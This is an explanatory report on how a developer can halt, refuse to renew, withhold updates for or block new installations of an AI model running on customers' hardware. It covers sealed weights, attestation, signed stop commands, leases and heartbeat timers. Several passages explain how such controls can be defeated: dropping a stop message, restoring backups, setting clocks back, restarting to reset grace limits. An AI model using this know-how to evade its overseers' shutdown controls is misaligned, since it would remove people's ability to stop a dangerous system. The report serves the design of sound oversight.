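# What a developer can revoke once an AI model runs on a customer's hardware

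## Self-hosting and the four powers a developer may keep

A self-hosted AI model runs on hardware that the customer owns or controls. Most commercial models run on the servers of the developer or a cloud company, and customers send their questions over the internet. The law or their own rules bar some banks, ministries and manufacturers from sending certain data off-site, and a few developers now offer them proprietary models to run in-house. A developer that does this gives up some of the control it has over a model on its own servers.

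Suppose a developer has installed a model on the hardware of two hundred customers, and one of its engineers then finds that a certain way of phrasing a request gets the model to write working attack code against industrial control systems. If the model ran on the developer's own servers, the developer would switch it off. But these copies run on customers' machines, some of which have no connection to outside networks. The developer may be able to halt the running copies, refuse to issue a new key when the current one expires, withhold future versions, or prevent anyone from installing the model on another machine. Which of these it can do depends mostly on choices it made at delivery, before anyone knew of the danger.

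### What the customer receives

A model consists of a file of learned numbers, called weights, and a description of how to combine them. To run the model, a process called inference, the computer turns the user's input into numbers and multiplies them by the weights, layer after layer, until it produces an output. The largest models have from hundreds of billions to a few trillion weights, according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by Pattern Labs, a security company, and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Anyone with a readable copy of the weights can run the model and make more copies.

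RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, a catalogue of security controls, recommends encrypting weights in storage ("at rest") and on the network ("in transit"). These protections are not enough on a customer's server, because the multiplication needs the unencrypted numbers. Techniques for computing on encrypted numbers exist, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic judge them too immature for models of this size. The weights must therefore be unencrypted in the server's memory at some point, and on an ordinary server an administrator could read them there.

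Confidential computing, sometimes described as encryption "in use", closes that gap. A confidential virtual machine is a software computer inside a physical one. The processor encrypts its memory and keeps the physical machine's owner out, and debugging tools do not work inside it. The graphics chips that do most of the arithmetic must also be inside the protected zone, and some, such as Nvidia's H100, can decrypt data within their own private memory. A deployment is sealed if the weights are readable only inside hardware like this, so that the customer can use the model but not copy it, and unsealed if the customer can read and copy the weights.

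Sealing depends on the chip's security. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) notes that researchers have documented physical attacks on these chips, and that a valid signature looks the same after an attacker has extracted the signing key. An attacker who extracts the key unseals the deployment, possibly without the developer noticing.

### One server, from delivery to first answer

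Google sells a version of its Gemini models for customers' own machines, called Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected. Google's documentation describes how a customer sets it up. The customer first buys a Google-certified Dell server with eight Nvidia H200 chips, the only hardware the software runs on, according to Google Cloud's *Overview of Gemini on GDC connected API*. The customer installs the server, sends Google its service tags and orders the model. The customer also subscribes to an Intel certification service and gives Google the access keys, because later checks on the machine rely on Intel's technology. A Google technician then visits to install and configure the software. If Google declined to accept the order, set up the deployment on its side or send the technician, the customer would have bought the server but could not run Gemini on it.

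Once the software is in place and the confidential virtual machine starts, the developer uses remote attestation to check that the machine is genuine and unaltered. The hardware takes fingerprints of the start-up process, the operating system and the programs, and signs them with a key that only the hardware holds. A remote party checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with the expected ones, since an altered program gives a different fingerprint.

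Attestation matters for control because a key can depend on it. In the reference design that Pattern Labs and Anthropic set out, the weights can sit encrypted on the customer's disks, and a key server elsewhere holds the key. The exchange, known as key release, goes as follows:

1. The key server holds the key that decrypts the weights.
2. The confidential virtual machine opens a secure channel to the key server, through ordinary programs on the host.
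3. It sends its signed attestation, which includes a fresh public key that it has just made.
4. The key server checks the attestation, encrypts the weights key so that only this virtual machine can open it, and sends it back.

The machine then decrypts and loads the weights. If the developer runs the key server, this step requires the developer's cooperation, which it can refuse without touching the customer's hardware.

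A restart may require a new release of the weights key. In a Google Cloud reference design for confidential model serving, each workload generates its own key pair for users' requests at start-up, and the private key is lost when the workload ends. If a deployment likewise keeps the weights key only in memory, every restart needs a new release, but if it stores the key on site, it can restart without anyone's involvement.

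The customer's administrator does the remaining steps, using the commands in Google Cloud's *Create and manage endpoints* to create an endpoint (an address on the local network), deploy the model to it and send a request. The machine in the customer's server room produces the answer. The access token sent with the request lasts twelve hours, but the customer generates the next one with its own credentials, so Google can't end access by letting the token lapse. The administrator can also remove the model with one command. However, the deployment needs a constant connection to Google for attestation, and the virtual machines shut down if that signal fails for more than 30 minutes.

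The location of the key server affects whether a developer can later revoke a model. Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider putting the server in the developer's account with the cloud company that hosts the model, on the developer's own machine, or inside the confidential virtual machine. They compare these options mainly by how well they protect against theft, and report that RAND's two highest security levels, meant for models with dangerous capabilities, effectively require the key to stay inside the protected hardware. A key that never leaves the customer's machine is hard to steal, but the developer has no later chance to refuse to release it without building a separate check into the software.

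### The range of arrangements

Open weights, which the developer publishes for anyone to download, are at one end of the range. In *VCF 9.1.1*, a walk-through for VMware administrators, Lam (2026) downloads Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8, copies them to a private registry and runs them on his own Nvidia card. No step needs Google or Alibaba, and even the files he downloads are versions that third parties converted and re-uploaded. Large companies do this too. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns* relays a report that the aerospace company Northrop Grumman runs open models on servers with no outside connection.

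A developer can also supply licensed unsealed weights, which means giving one customer a readable file under a licence that limits its use. Help Net Security reports that customers are pressing AI labs to supply frontier models for infrastructure that the customers control, though it names no lab that has handed over readable weights. It says that after the weights leave, the developer has no technical means of enforcing the contract. The standard it reports on, from the confidential-computing company OPAQUE, is meant to convert such deals into sealed ones.

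Gemini on a customer's Dell server is sealed and connected, meaning it keeps a network link to Google. Google also sells an air-gapped version, which *New innovations in Google Distributed Cloud* (Sambi, 2026) describes as fully disconnected and running on hardware that Google supplies. Google Cloud says this version is authorised for US Secret and Top Secret missions. Claude has also run on classified networks. It is a little less certain that Google's air-gapped version is sealed. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Google's platform supports confidential computing on both its processors and its graphics chips, which makes sealing possible, but air-gapped customers may not all run Gemini that way. An air-gapped machine cannot contact a distant key server when it starts, so the key must already be on site or be delivered by hand.

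In the newest arrangement, a partner cloud company holds the weights on the customer's premises. On 2 December 2026 Amazon's cloud division, AWS, began offering Claude in customers' own data centres through a product called AI Factories. The customer provides space and power, and AWS installs and operates the machines under Anthropic's security requirements, according to Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership* (2026). OpenAI's models are due to be offered the same way, according to Business Quarter's *AWS expands on-premises enterprise AI capabilities* (2026). "Self-hosted" is a loose description of this arrangement, since the customer controls the building more than the computers in it. Cornelißen's *Claude on-premises* (2026) notes that German companies hoping for independence still depend on both AWS and Anthropic.

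### The four powers

Halting running inference means stopping a copy of the model while it is answering requests. This takes either a command sent over a network or someone with physical access to the machine. The software must also carry out the command even if the customer doesn't want it to. If the weights are unsealed, the customer can load them into other software and keep running the model.

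Refusing key renewal means declining to issue the next permission when the present one expires. This is possible only if the developer has set up a lease, a permission to run that lapses unless renewed. The developer does not have to send anything to refuse, but the customer needs a link or a courier to get a renewal. The weights must be sealed, because an expiry date cannot be technically enforced on a file that the customer can already read. The software must also fail closed, stopping when it cannot check with the developer, rather than fail open and keep running.

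Withholding updates means not supplying the next version of the model or the software around it. It affects only future versions and requires no link, sealing or consent. It is easy to confuse with its opposite, pushing an update. A developer that can install a new version on the customer's machine without asking could install one that removes the model, which would have the same effect as a halt.

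Blocking new installations means preventing the model from starting on a machine where it does not yet run. If the weights are sealed, the developer can do this by refusing to give the new machine a key, without needing a connection to the machines already in service. If the weights are unsealed, the developer can only stop giving out copies itself, and existing holders can still make their own.

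| Power | Acts on | Network link to the deployment | Sealed weights | Customer's consent at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halting running inference | A running process | Yes, or a visit to the machine | Yes, if the halt is to last against the customer's will | No, if the developer controls the software; otherwise yes |
| Refusing key renewal | A future permission | No; the customer needs a way to obtain renewals | Yes | No; the customer accepted the lease beforehand |
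| Withholding updates | A future version | No | No | No |
| Blocking new installations | A future copy | No | Yes, to stop copies that customers could make | No |

### Why one power does not bring another

A developer that controls key release can block new installations, and can block restarts if the key is held only in memory, but this control alone does not let it stop copies that are already running. A machine that has loaded its weights no longer needs the key server. That is why Pattern Labs and Anthropic can suggest that, for particularly risky models, the operator might keep the server offline and connect it only when weights need decrypting. To stop running copies through the key, the developer also needs a lease.

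The same caution applies to promises of revocation. OPAQUE's standard lets a developer withdraw access later, but in the exchange that Help Net Security describes, the revocation check happens when a workload launches, before it gets its key. On that description, withdrawing access would block the next launch, but stopping a workload already in progress would take something more, such as an expiring key or a remote stop. Similarly, Pattern Labs and Anthropic insist that an operator who retires a flawed virtual machine image must remove its access to the key, or an attacker could restart the old image and get the weights. Removing access keeps the image from getting the key on future starts, but a flawed image already running elsewhere keeps the weights it has loaded.

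A developer may also keep one of these powers and still be unable to prevent a customer from running the model. A customer who holds the key on site can restart the model after the developer stops it remotely. If Google withheld updates by no longer publishing new versions of Gemma, Lam's copy would run exactly as before. If an air-gapped customer has a key with no expiry date, the developer can refuse to equip a second machine but cannot withhold anything the first one needs.

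With a partner cloud, different companies may hold different powers. Cloud services have a control plane, the administrative interface through which an operator can shut services down or reconfigure them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that it typically remains even where operators have no access to the data inside, so an operator can stop a model that it cannot read. In AI Factories that interface runs through AWS, and Business Quarter reports that each installation stays tied to a parent AWS region for management. If Anthropic wanted to halt Claude in a customer's data centre, the most direct route would probably be to ask AWS, and the contract between them would determine how quickly AWS had to agree.

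## Halting a model that is already running

Deleting the developer's copy of the decryption key does not halt a model that is already running. The decrypted weights are already in memory, so the model will keep answering requests.

On its own servers, a developer can get round this by making every request depend on a fresh permission. OpenAI announced such a system, Control Room, for its research computers on 9 November 2026. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026) describes how it works. A research job registers with Control Room and attaches the identifier it receives to each request it makes to a model. The software that runs the model checks with Control Room whether the job may continue before fulfilling each request. If a person or a monitoring system has stopped the job, the check fails and output ends. Stopping a job can take up to 35 seconds, according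 to The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new kill switch can stop ‘rogue’ AI models in 35 seconds*, because the software briefly reuses recent permissions to cope with the volume of requests. Output also ends if Control Room itself goes down.

OpenAI owns every part of that chain. To halt a model on a customer's hardware, the developer has to either build a similar dependence into the deployment beforehand or send a command that the deployment will carry out.

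### The steps of a commanded stop

Suppose a chemical manufacturer is one of the two hundred customers whose copies of the model can write attack code against industrial control systems. Its deployment is sealed and connected, and the developer wants to shut the model down today. Stopping it takes eight steps, and the customer, the network or the host (the physical machine and its ordinary software) can make most of them fail.

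1. Authorise the stop. Someone at the developer must have the power to order it, and the contract must settle whether the customer has a veto. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* asks whether the vendor or the customer's chief information officer gets to press the button. If the contract requires the customer's consent, a refusal ends the attempt here.
2. Sign the command. The developer adds a digital signature, made with a private key, which lets the deployment check where the command came from. The command also needs a sequence number, or someone who recorded an old command could send it again. This happens on the developer's premises, so nobody on the customer's side can prevent it.
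3. Deliver it. The command crosses the customer's network and then passes through the host on its way to the confidential virtual machine. Encryption prevents the host from altering the command, but the host can still drop it. So can a firewall, and so can anyone who unplugs the cable.
4. Verify it inside the deployment. Software in the virtual machine checks the signature, the sequence number and whether the command names this machine. If the customer deletes the check, the machine's fingerprint changes and it gets no key at its next start. The host can still cause trouble if the software relies on it for the time, because a clock set forward makes a valid command look expired.
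5. End the process. The software refuses new requests and shuts down inference. Work that the model has already handed to other systems may continue. Gulf News' *AI’s kill switch* gives the example of an AI agent, a program that acts on a model's outputs, that has already sent a payment instruction: stopping the agent may not cancel the payment. The article also reports guidance from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre that an emergency control may need to cut network links as well as processes.
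6. Wipe the memory. The software overwrites the weights and any leftover data. If the host shuts the virtual machine down before the wipe finishes, the customer gains little so long as the sealing holds, since the customer could not read that memory anyway.
7. Prevent a restart. The encrypted weights may still be on the customer's disks. If the key is on site too, the stop must delete it or leave a marker that forbids starting. But the host controls the disks, and a customer could restore yesterday's backup, which has the key and lacks the marker. The marker has to sit somewhere the customer can't rewind, such as a counter in the chip or the developer's own key server.
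8. Return proof. The hardware signs a statement that the stop routine ran, and the statement travels back over the same network. If it never arrives, the developer cannot tell a stopped model from a running one with a broken connection. A proof that does arrive covers one virtual machine and no other copy.

The easiest way for a customer to defeat a stop command is to block its delivery, which takes no technical skill. So the deployment also has to stop when it loses contact with the developer, as Gemini's does when its heartbeat fails for 30 minutes.

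### A command carried out inside the sealed environment

*Trustworthy and Controllable Professional Knowledge Utilization in Large Language Models* (Cai, An and colleagues, 2025) describes the most complete published design for a signed stop, a system called PKUS. It was built at Peking University for a different purpose, to let a data owner, such as a law firm, lend its expertise to someone else's language model and later take it back. The expertise is held in an adapter, a small set of extra weights that adjusts the output of a larger model, the backbone. The backbone runs on ordinary graphics cards that the owner does not trust, while the adapter runs only inside a confidential virtual machine.

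In the AegisProto protocol, the owner starts revocation by sending a signed request. The software inside the protected zone verifies the request, then runs an erasure routine that writes zeros over the adapter, the list of permitted users and any half-finished work. The routine uses special writes so that the compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions, does not remove the zeroing as unnecessary. The hardware then signs a final attestation containing a revocation marker, which goes back to the owner. The erasure routine is part of the fingerprinted software, so the owner can check that it is there before handing anything over.

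The design also handles restarts fairly well. The software image stores no adapters, so the owner has to upload the adapter again after a restart. Delivery remains a weakness, since the owner's messages pass through a host that the operator runs. Cai and colleagues treat a missing marker as a sign that the erasure did not finish. But a hostile operator could let the erasure finish and discard the proof, so the owner can conclude from a missing marker only that something went wrong.

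The system is about 5,000 lines of code, and the paper mainly evaluates its speed and accuracy. Accuracy stayed within one percentage point of the best alternative. With GPT-2 Large as the backbone, an average request took 12.0 seconds, compared with 7.1 seconds on graphics cards without protection. With Llama-3.2-1B, it took 8.3 seconds, compared with 5.2. The paper states that erasing the model to revoke access takes "seconds" but gives no timings, and its security analysis is a qualitative comparison with cryptographic methods.

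The tests were also far smaller in scale than a frontier model would require. The adapters had between 0.9 and 2.1 million weights, and the protected machine had 16 gigabytes of memory, too little for a model with hundreds of billions of weights. Revocation also leaves the model's main weights, or backbone, running, because PKUS never protected them. In the tests, revoking the adapter would still have removed a great deal of ability, since GPT-2 Large scored 82.3 out of 100 on a reading-comprehension test with its adapter and 0.1 without it. But a frontier model that writes attack code probably learned to do so in its main weights, which PKUS leaves unprotected.

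The protocol might still work for a whole model. Cai and colleagues kept the backbone out of the protected zone partly because running everything on a protected processor was about ten to seventeen times slower than on graphics cards. They also rejected today's confidential graphics chips, which form a single protected zone and so cannot erase one owner's adapter while leaving another's in place. That limitation does not affect a developer that wants to erase an entire model. A Google-certified server already runs Gemini in confidential virtual machines, and adding a signed erasure routine there looks more like an engineering task than a research problem, though Cai and colleagues did not attempt it.

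*Verifiable and Confidential DNN Inference on Low-End Edge Devices* (2026) presents a comparable prototype for small devices. The prototype has a function that destroys the protected model, and it changes the authorised user or the usage limit only when it receives a message signed by the owner. It blocks interruptions while a computation runs, to prevent tampering, so stopping the model would presumably have to wait until the computation ends.

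A stop command reaches only copies of the model inside the protected zone. *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (2025) points out that this kind of hardware protects the place where a model runs but not the model file, so it cannot control a working copy that gets out. Such a copy has no software to receive the command.

### Remote administration

A developer that administers the software on a customer's machine may not need a special command to stop a model. Google Cloud's *How Distributed Cloud connected works* describes how Google engineers remotely monitor machines in the product line on which on-premises Gemini runs, install updates and security patches, and fix configuration problems. That description covers hardware that Google supplies, whereas a Gemini customer buys its own Dell server. According to Google Cloud, the customer maintains that server, and Google supplies, deploys and manages the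 software. Anyone who can replace the software on a machine can presumably shut it down, so Google could very likely halt Gemini on a connected server. Sealing would not prevent this, since it only keeps an administrator from reading the model.

This route needs no new software inside the sealed environment, and the company's engineers already use the same access to install patches. But it depends on the customer's network. Google Cloud's *Installation requirements* instructs the customer to open its firewall to several kinds of Google traffic. Some management traffic uses its own ports, which a customer could close without affecting anything else. The rest shares a port and a range of addresses with the attestation service, so a simple rule that blocked it would also block attestation and stop the model half an hour later. Google Cloud does not specify which connection an emergency stop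 would use. Other programs on Google's connected machines can run for up to seven days after a customer cuts off contact.

As of July 2026, Google Cloud's *Order Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API* restricted Gemini on connected hardware to evaluation and testing and barred commercial or production use. The only model offered was Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller model from 2025.

### Asking a partner cloud or the customer

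When a partner runs the machines, as AWS does in AI Factories, the partner halts the model at the developer's request. Cirrascale, a cloud company, delivers and supports Gemini on customers' premises in both connected and air-gapped form, so Google could in principle ask Cirrascale's staff to help stop it. According to an article reposted on longform.social, Cirrascale also says that its machines turn themselves off if someone breaks into them, and that the model is then gone. Google does not have to order this shutdown.

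The developer can also ask the customer to remove the model. A willing administrator could do this in minutes with the removal commands that Google Cloud documents. The customer's willingness will depend on who is in danger. If the model is leaking a manufacturer's own files, the manufacturer will want it off at least as much as the developer does. It may be less eager if the danger is to a water utility in another country and the shutdown would disrupt its own production line. If someone inside the company is using the model to write attack code, the request could warn the attacker.

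Vendors sell tools for halting a running model, and the customer controls them. Help Net Security's *JetStream Security enables on-demand shutdown of compromised AI agents* (2026) describes one that shuts down a single agent and leaves a company's other AI systems running. Sentry, which NVIDIA announced in September 2026, monitors agents from a separate processor and can quarantine one within milliseconds, according to Gulf News' *Nvidia builds hardware ‘kill switch’ to stop AI agents that go rogue*. The operator's policies determine what Sentry blocks (Hardwareluxx, *NVIDIA überwacht NVIDIA*). Neither product lets the model's developer switch off the model.

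| Route | Who ends the model | How the customer can prevent it | Evidence the developer gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed command in a sealed deployment | Software inside the virtual machine | Block the message | A signed attestation, if it gets through |
| Remote administration | The developer's engineers | Close the management ports or cut the link | Whatever the management software reports |
| Partner cloud | The partner's engineers | Cut the link or bar staff from the building | The partner's report |
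| Customer, on request | The customer's administrator | Decline | The customer's word, or a lost connection |

We found no vendor that documents a way to deliberately stop a frontier model remotely on a customer's hardware. Google comes closest, with removal commands for the customer, remote management by its own staff and an automatic shutdown when the heartbeat fails. But its documentation for connected Gemini doesn't describe an emergency stop that Google itself can issue. A contract or an internal procedure may provide for one, and other vendors may have tools they don't publicise. Customers and regulators can't rely on a power that isn't publicly documented, and nobody outside the company can test whether it works.

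### The stop channel as a hazard

If a developer has a channel for halting two hundred deployments, anyone who steals the signing key can halt them too. The developer could also misuse the channel, for instance to pressure a customer in a fee dispute, or an engineer could halt the wrong customers' models by mistake. Many of these customers chose self-hosting to avoid giving an outside company this kind of control.

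NVIDIA made the best-known version of the argument against kill switches in August 2025, about chips. China's cyber regulator had called the company in over claims that its H20 chips could track their location and be shut down remotely (Schneier 2025, *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*). There were also proposals in Washington to require tracking or disabling features in chips (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*). NVIDIA responded to both in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which called built-in kill switches "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" and a single point of failure in machines that run hospital scanners and air-traffic radar. It compared them to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake. It also cited the Clipper Chip, a US government encryption chip from 1993 with built-in official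 access, in which researchers found flaws that outsiders could exploit.

NVIDIA had chips to sell in both countries, but the argument does not depend on its motives. Part of it applies only to hardware, because a flaw wired into a chip is permanent and affects everything the chip runs. A stop for one model is software that the developer can patch, and it does not affect the customer's scanners. NVIDIA accepts optional software features that the user controls, which is consistent with its later launch of Sentry. But a stop that works against the customer's will is not under the user's control, and the worry about a single point of failure applies to the developer's signing key as much as to a chip.

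Signed update channels can accept packages they should reject. *Trust Mechanisms for Offline Generative AI at the Edge* (2026) reports tests of signed update packages for an AI system running on a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer. The first version of the checking software verified the signature against any trusted key but checked revocation only for the key the package named, so it accepted a package signed with a revoked key if the package named the current one. The researchers found the mistake in review and fixed it. They also signed a package containing 150 false passages with the genuine key, and it passed the check, because a signature identifies the sender but doesn't establish that the contents are safe.

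An attacker who takes over a remote administration channel can install software on the customer's machines, which is much worse than the outage they could cause through a channel that can only stop a model. Google's customers already accept a remote administration channel for maintenance. Although a separate, narrower stop command would be one more thing to get wrong, it would add comparatively little danger for them.

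A developer can reduce the risk from a stolen key by requiring several signers to approve a stop command. Suppose a thief has a 1 per cent chance of stealing any one signer's key, and each signer has a 10 per cent chance of being unreachable in an emergency. With one signer, the thief succeeds one time in a hundred and the developer can't send a stop one time in ten. If any three of five signers are enough, the thief's chance falls to about one in 100,000, and the developer fails less than one time in a hundred. These figures assume that the risks are independent, which they would not be if all five signers worked in the same office and received the same phishing email. Giving a key to an outside body would make the risks more independent and make it harder for the developer to misuse the stop command.

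A command that can only stop one model version in one deployment limits the damage further. JetStream says its shutdowns affect a single agent, are reversible and leave a timestamped record of who did what, and a developer's stop command could have the same features. To stop a dangerous model everywhere, the developer would then have to send two hundred commands instead of one, which a script can do, but a mistake in one command would affect only one customer.

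The developer can also choose how severe the response should be. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* reports that the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill before the US Congress, refers to throttling, suspending and shutting down. In the same article, Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio warns that a switch "triggered too aggressively or without clear standards" could itself cause economic harm. Suspension is easy to reverse, while a wipe may mean downloading the model again or waiting for a technician. A sensible rule would let one signer suspend a model for a few hours but require three to erase it. Throttling seems less useful against the manufacturer's copy, since an attacker may need only one good answer.

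## Refusing to renew a key or licence

A developer can also stop a model by refusing to renew its key or licence, if the software on the customer's machine has to request renewal every few hours and shuts down without it. The developer does not need to get a command through the customer's firewall. A customer can defeat a stop command by blocking the connection, but here that would also block the next renewal, and the software would shut down.

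The developer has to build this arrangement in at delivery, and it works only in a sealed deployment.

### Why a released key is not a lease

A decryption key is a number with no expiry date of its own. Once a key server has sent it to the chemical manufacturer's machine, the developer can't delete it from there.

The controls in cloud key services don't get round this. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a common arrangement, envelope encryption, in which one key encrypts the weights and a second key, which stays in the key service, encrypts the first. The service decrypts the first key only for machines that its access policy allows, so the developer can withdraw the manufacturer's access by editing the policy. But the edit takes effect only at the next request, which may not come until the machine restarts. Deleting the second key, or re-encrypting the weights on disk under a new one,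 also has no effect until then.

Expiry dates on attestation results can mislead in the same way. Google Cloud issues these results as OpenID Connect tokens, a standard format that other companies' systems accept, so a workload on Google's cloud can present its token to AWS and obtain a key that AWS holds. Once the token expires, the workload can no longer use it to request a key, but it can keep using a key it has already received.

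Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend logging every use of the key service to decrypt weights, so that the developer can trace illicit use. In an emergency, the developer could see from the log which machines had received the key.

A lease adds a timer to the software inside the sealed environment. A renewal could work like this:

1. Before the lease runs out, the virtual machine sends the developer's server a new attestation and a random number.
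2. The server checks the attestation and looks for the customer on its list of permitted customers.
3. If both are in order, the server signs a permission that contains the random number and a period of validity.
4. The software in the virtual machine checks the signature and the number, then resets its timer.
5. If the timer reaches zero, the software stops inference and erases the weights and the key.

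The random number prevents the customer from recording an old permission and reusing it. Sealing and attestation protect the timer from the customer, as they protect the software that checks a stop command.

The timer needs a clock that the customer can't set back. NVIDIA's system for renting out its software refuses a licence if the clocks on the customer's machine and the licence server differ by more than 10 minutes, according to NVIDIA's *NLS client fails to acquire a license*. That check happens when the machine requests a licence. Between requests, the expiry date depends on the machine's own clock, so a developer that expects the customer to tamper with it would want the timer to use a clock inside the processor.

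Refusal therefore stops a running model only if the software checks its lease while it runs and fails closed.

| What the deployment does | Running copy after a refusal | Restart after a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Gets the key at start-up and keeps it in memory | Keeps running | Fails |
| Gets the key once and stores it on site | Keeps running | Succeeds |
| Renews a lease but fails open | Keeps running, perhaps with warnings | Succeeds if the key is on site |
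| Renews a lease and fails closed | Stops when the lease and any grace period end | Fails once the lease has ended |

### How long a refusal takes to work

Three numbers determine the delay. The validity, L, is how long each permission lasts. The renewal interval, r, is the time between renewals, and it has to be shorter than L. The grace period, g, is any extra time the software keeps running after the permission expires.

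Suppose the developer refuses every renewal from a certain moment. The copy last renewed some time before that moment; call this time *a*. It lies between zero, if the copy has only just renewed, and r, if its next renewal was about to happen. The current permission has L − *a* left to run, and the copy stops g after that:

delay = L − *a* + g

The longest delay is L + g, when *a* is zero, and the shortest is L − r + g, when *a* equals r. If the refusal is equally likely to come at any point in the cycle, *a* averages r/2, so the average delay is L − r/2 + g.

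If a lease lasts 24 hours, renews every 8 hours and has no grace period, a copy keeps running for about 16 to 24 hours after the developer starts refusing renewals, or 20 hours on average. For example, if the manufacturer's copy renews at 06:00, its permission lasts until 06:00 the next day. The copy runs for almost 24 more hours if the developer starts refusing at 06:01, and for about 16 if the developer starts at 13:59, just before the next renewal.

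If the two hundred customers' renewals were spread evenly over the day, no copy would stop in the first 16 hours. About 25 would then stop each hour until the last stopped at 24 hours. If every deployment renewed on the same schedule, they would all stop together, at some point between 16 and 24 hours.

Renewing more often makes a refusal take effect later, because a copy that renews often nearly always has almost a full lease left. With the same 24-hour lease and a renewal every hour, a copy stops 23 to 24 hours after the refusal, on average 3.5 hours later than with a renewal every 8 hours. To stop copies sooner, the developer has to shorten L or g.

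More frequent renewal does protect the customer against a lost connection. A copy is sure to keep running through any outage shorter than L − r + g, which is also the shortest possible delay between a refusal and the copy stopping. Software inside the virtual machine cannot tell whether the developer has stopped answering or the connection has failed. A developer that promises customers the model will survive any 16-hour outage must therefore accept that every copy will run for at least 16 hours after the developer stops answering.

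The developer can stop a copy sooner by having its server answer a renewal request with a signed "no", which the software can treat as an order to stop at once. The copy then stops at its next renewal request, at most r after the decision and r/2 on average (4 hours in the example). But the signed "no" has to get through the customer's network, as a commanded stop does, and a customer that drops it can keep using the model for the rest of the lease. The manufacturer's IT department would probably let the message through if an outside hacker were misusing the model, but an employee who was misusing it and controlled the firewall would block it.

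### Gemini's 30-minute heartbeat

Gemini has the shortest documented limit of this kind. According to the June 2026 version of Google Cloud's overview, the confidential virtual machines shut down after more than 30 consecutive minutes without a heartbeat and stay down until the heartbeat returns.

Because the failures must be consecutive, a connection that drops for 20 minutes every hour never triggers the shutdown. Each successful heartbeat presumably restarts the count. In the formula, L is about 30 minutes and g is zero. Google Cloud does not state r, but if the heartbeat came once a minute, a copy would stop 29 to 30 minutes after Google stopped answering.

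Google Cloud describes the shutdown as a response to a lost connection, not as a way to revoke the model. But Google runs one end of the heartbeat, so it could presumably cause a shutdown by no longer answering a particular customer. In its overview, Google also tells customers to contact their representative to resolve attestation failures, which suggests that some failures persist after the connection is restored. The overview does not specify whether a heartbeat that arrives but fails its check counts as an interruption, or whether it makes the machine stop sooner.

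When the heartbeat returns, the virtual machines can run again. They would probably have to repeat attestation, get the weights key again and reload the weights, so the model would come back some time after the connection. The overview mentions no way for a customer to extend the 30 minutes. A customer can only make its connection more reliable, for instance by buying a second line from another provider. Google requires a line with at least 1 gigabit per second down and 100 megabits per second up.

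A server can still produce a lot of text in half an hour. Google Cloud's overview gives no speed for Gemini 2.5 Flash on this hardware, but at an assumed 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per second across all users, the server would produce 9 million tokens, or nearly 7 million words, in that time. At 1,000 tokens per second the total would be 1.8 million tokens, and at 20,000 it would be 36 million.

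If a working attack program takes 10,000 tokens, the server could write 900 of them in that half-hour if it did nothing else. A single user receiving 100 tokens per second would have the first program in under two minutes. The heartbeat therefore limits how much a misused copy can produce after Google stops answering, but it is far too slow to prevent the first harmful answer. Under the 24-hour lease in the earlier example, the same server would produce an average of 360 million tokens before it stopped, 40 times as many as in the half-hour.

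### What NVIDIA's licences do when they expire

NVIDIA's licence system controls software that divides one graphics chip among several virtual machines. The system doesn't control AI models, but NVIDIA publishes its settings in detail, and they show several ways a lease can be weaker than it looks.

A virtual machine borrows a licence from a licence server when it starts and returns it when it shuts down. The customer's administrator sets how long a licence lasts. The virtual machine can request a length from 10 minutes to seven days, according to Luk (2021), a blogger who writes for administrators. The server's minimum and maximum override the request. NVIDIA gives the example of a one-day licence that the machine tries to renew after 20 per cent of that time, or every 4.8 hours. If the connection fails, the customer has 19.2 hours to restore it. With these settings, a refusal to renew would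 take effect after 19.2 to 24 hours, or 21.6 on average.

That calculation assumes that NVIDIA runs the licence server, as it does for customers who use the cloud version. NVIDIA also offers a version that runs on the customer's own premises with no connection to NVIDIA. The customer downloads a file of licences from NVIDIA's website and loads it by hand, and since release 3.4 of the system that file has been valid for three years. A virtual machine may therefore renew every 4.8 hours with a local server whose own permission lasts for years. If NVIDIA refused this customer, the machines would go on renewing until the file or the licences in it expired. For a developer, the relevant L is therefore how long the permission it issues remains valid, even if the leases further down the chain are shorter.

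Customers can also set the licence server to let machines keep their licences while switched off, a setting called offline lease. This is convenient for laptops and harmless for graphics software, but it would let a copy of a dangerous model restart without contacting anyone until the lease ended.

NVIDIA's *Virtual GPU Client Licensing User Guide* describes software that slows down before it stops when a virtual machine has no licence. The machine starts at full capability. After 20 minutes without a licence, the display drops to 15 frames per second and programs that use CUDA, NVIDIA's system for general computing on graphics chips, run more slowly. After 24 hours CUDA stops working, and an AI model that depends on it would stop too. These times are measured from when the machine started, so restarting it would apparently give another 20 minutes at full speed. The delay gives a customer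 time to fix a broken licence server, but a developer could not use the same rule for a dangerous model, because an administrator could avoid the limits by restarting the machine every 20 minutes.

For some configurations, NVIDIA relies on the contract alone. The machine borrows no licence, but the status command still reports the product as licensed. NVIDIA could not refuse a renewal in these configurations, because the machine never requests one. Another NVIDIA product does enforce expiry. NVIDIA's *NMX Manager (NMX-M) Documentation* describes a 60-day evaluation licence. When it expires, the software blocks programs from using its interface until the customer applies a new licence.

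An administrator can also take a licence back before it expires. NVIDIA provides this "force release" mainly for machines that crashed or were deleted, since the server otherwise counts their licences as in use until they expire. NVIDIA limits releases of individual machines to 10 per cent of a server's licences per day, and allows five bulk releases before the customer has to reset the limit. These limits make sense if a released machine can keep working for a while, because a customer could then give its licence to a second machine and run both at once. A developer that builds a lease for an AI model should not assume that removing a customer from the server's list will affect the customer's machine before its permission ends.

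NVIDIA's driver enforces the licence from a virtual machine that the customer administers. This is adequate for collecting fees from companies that mostly intend to pay, but it would be weak protection against a customer determined to keep a dangerous model running. Stopping such a customer requires the timer to be inside the sealed environment.

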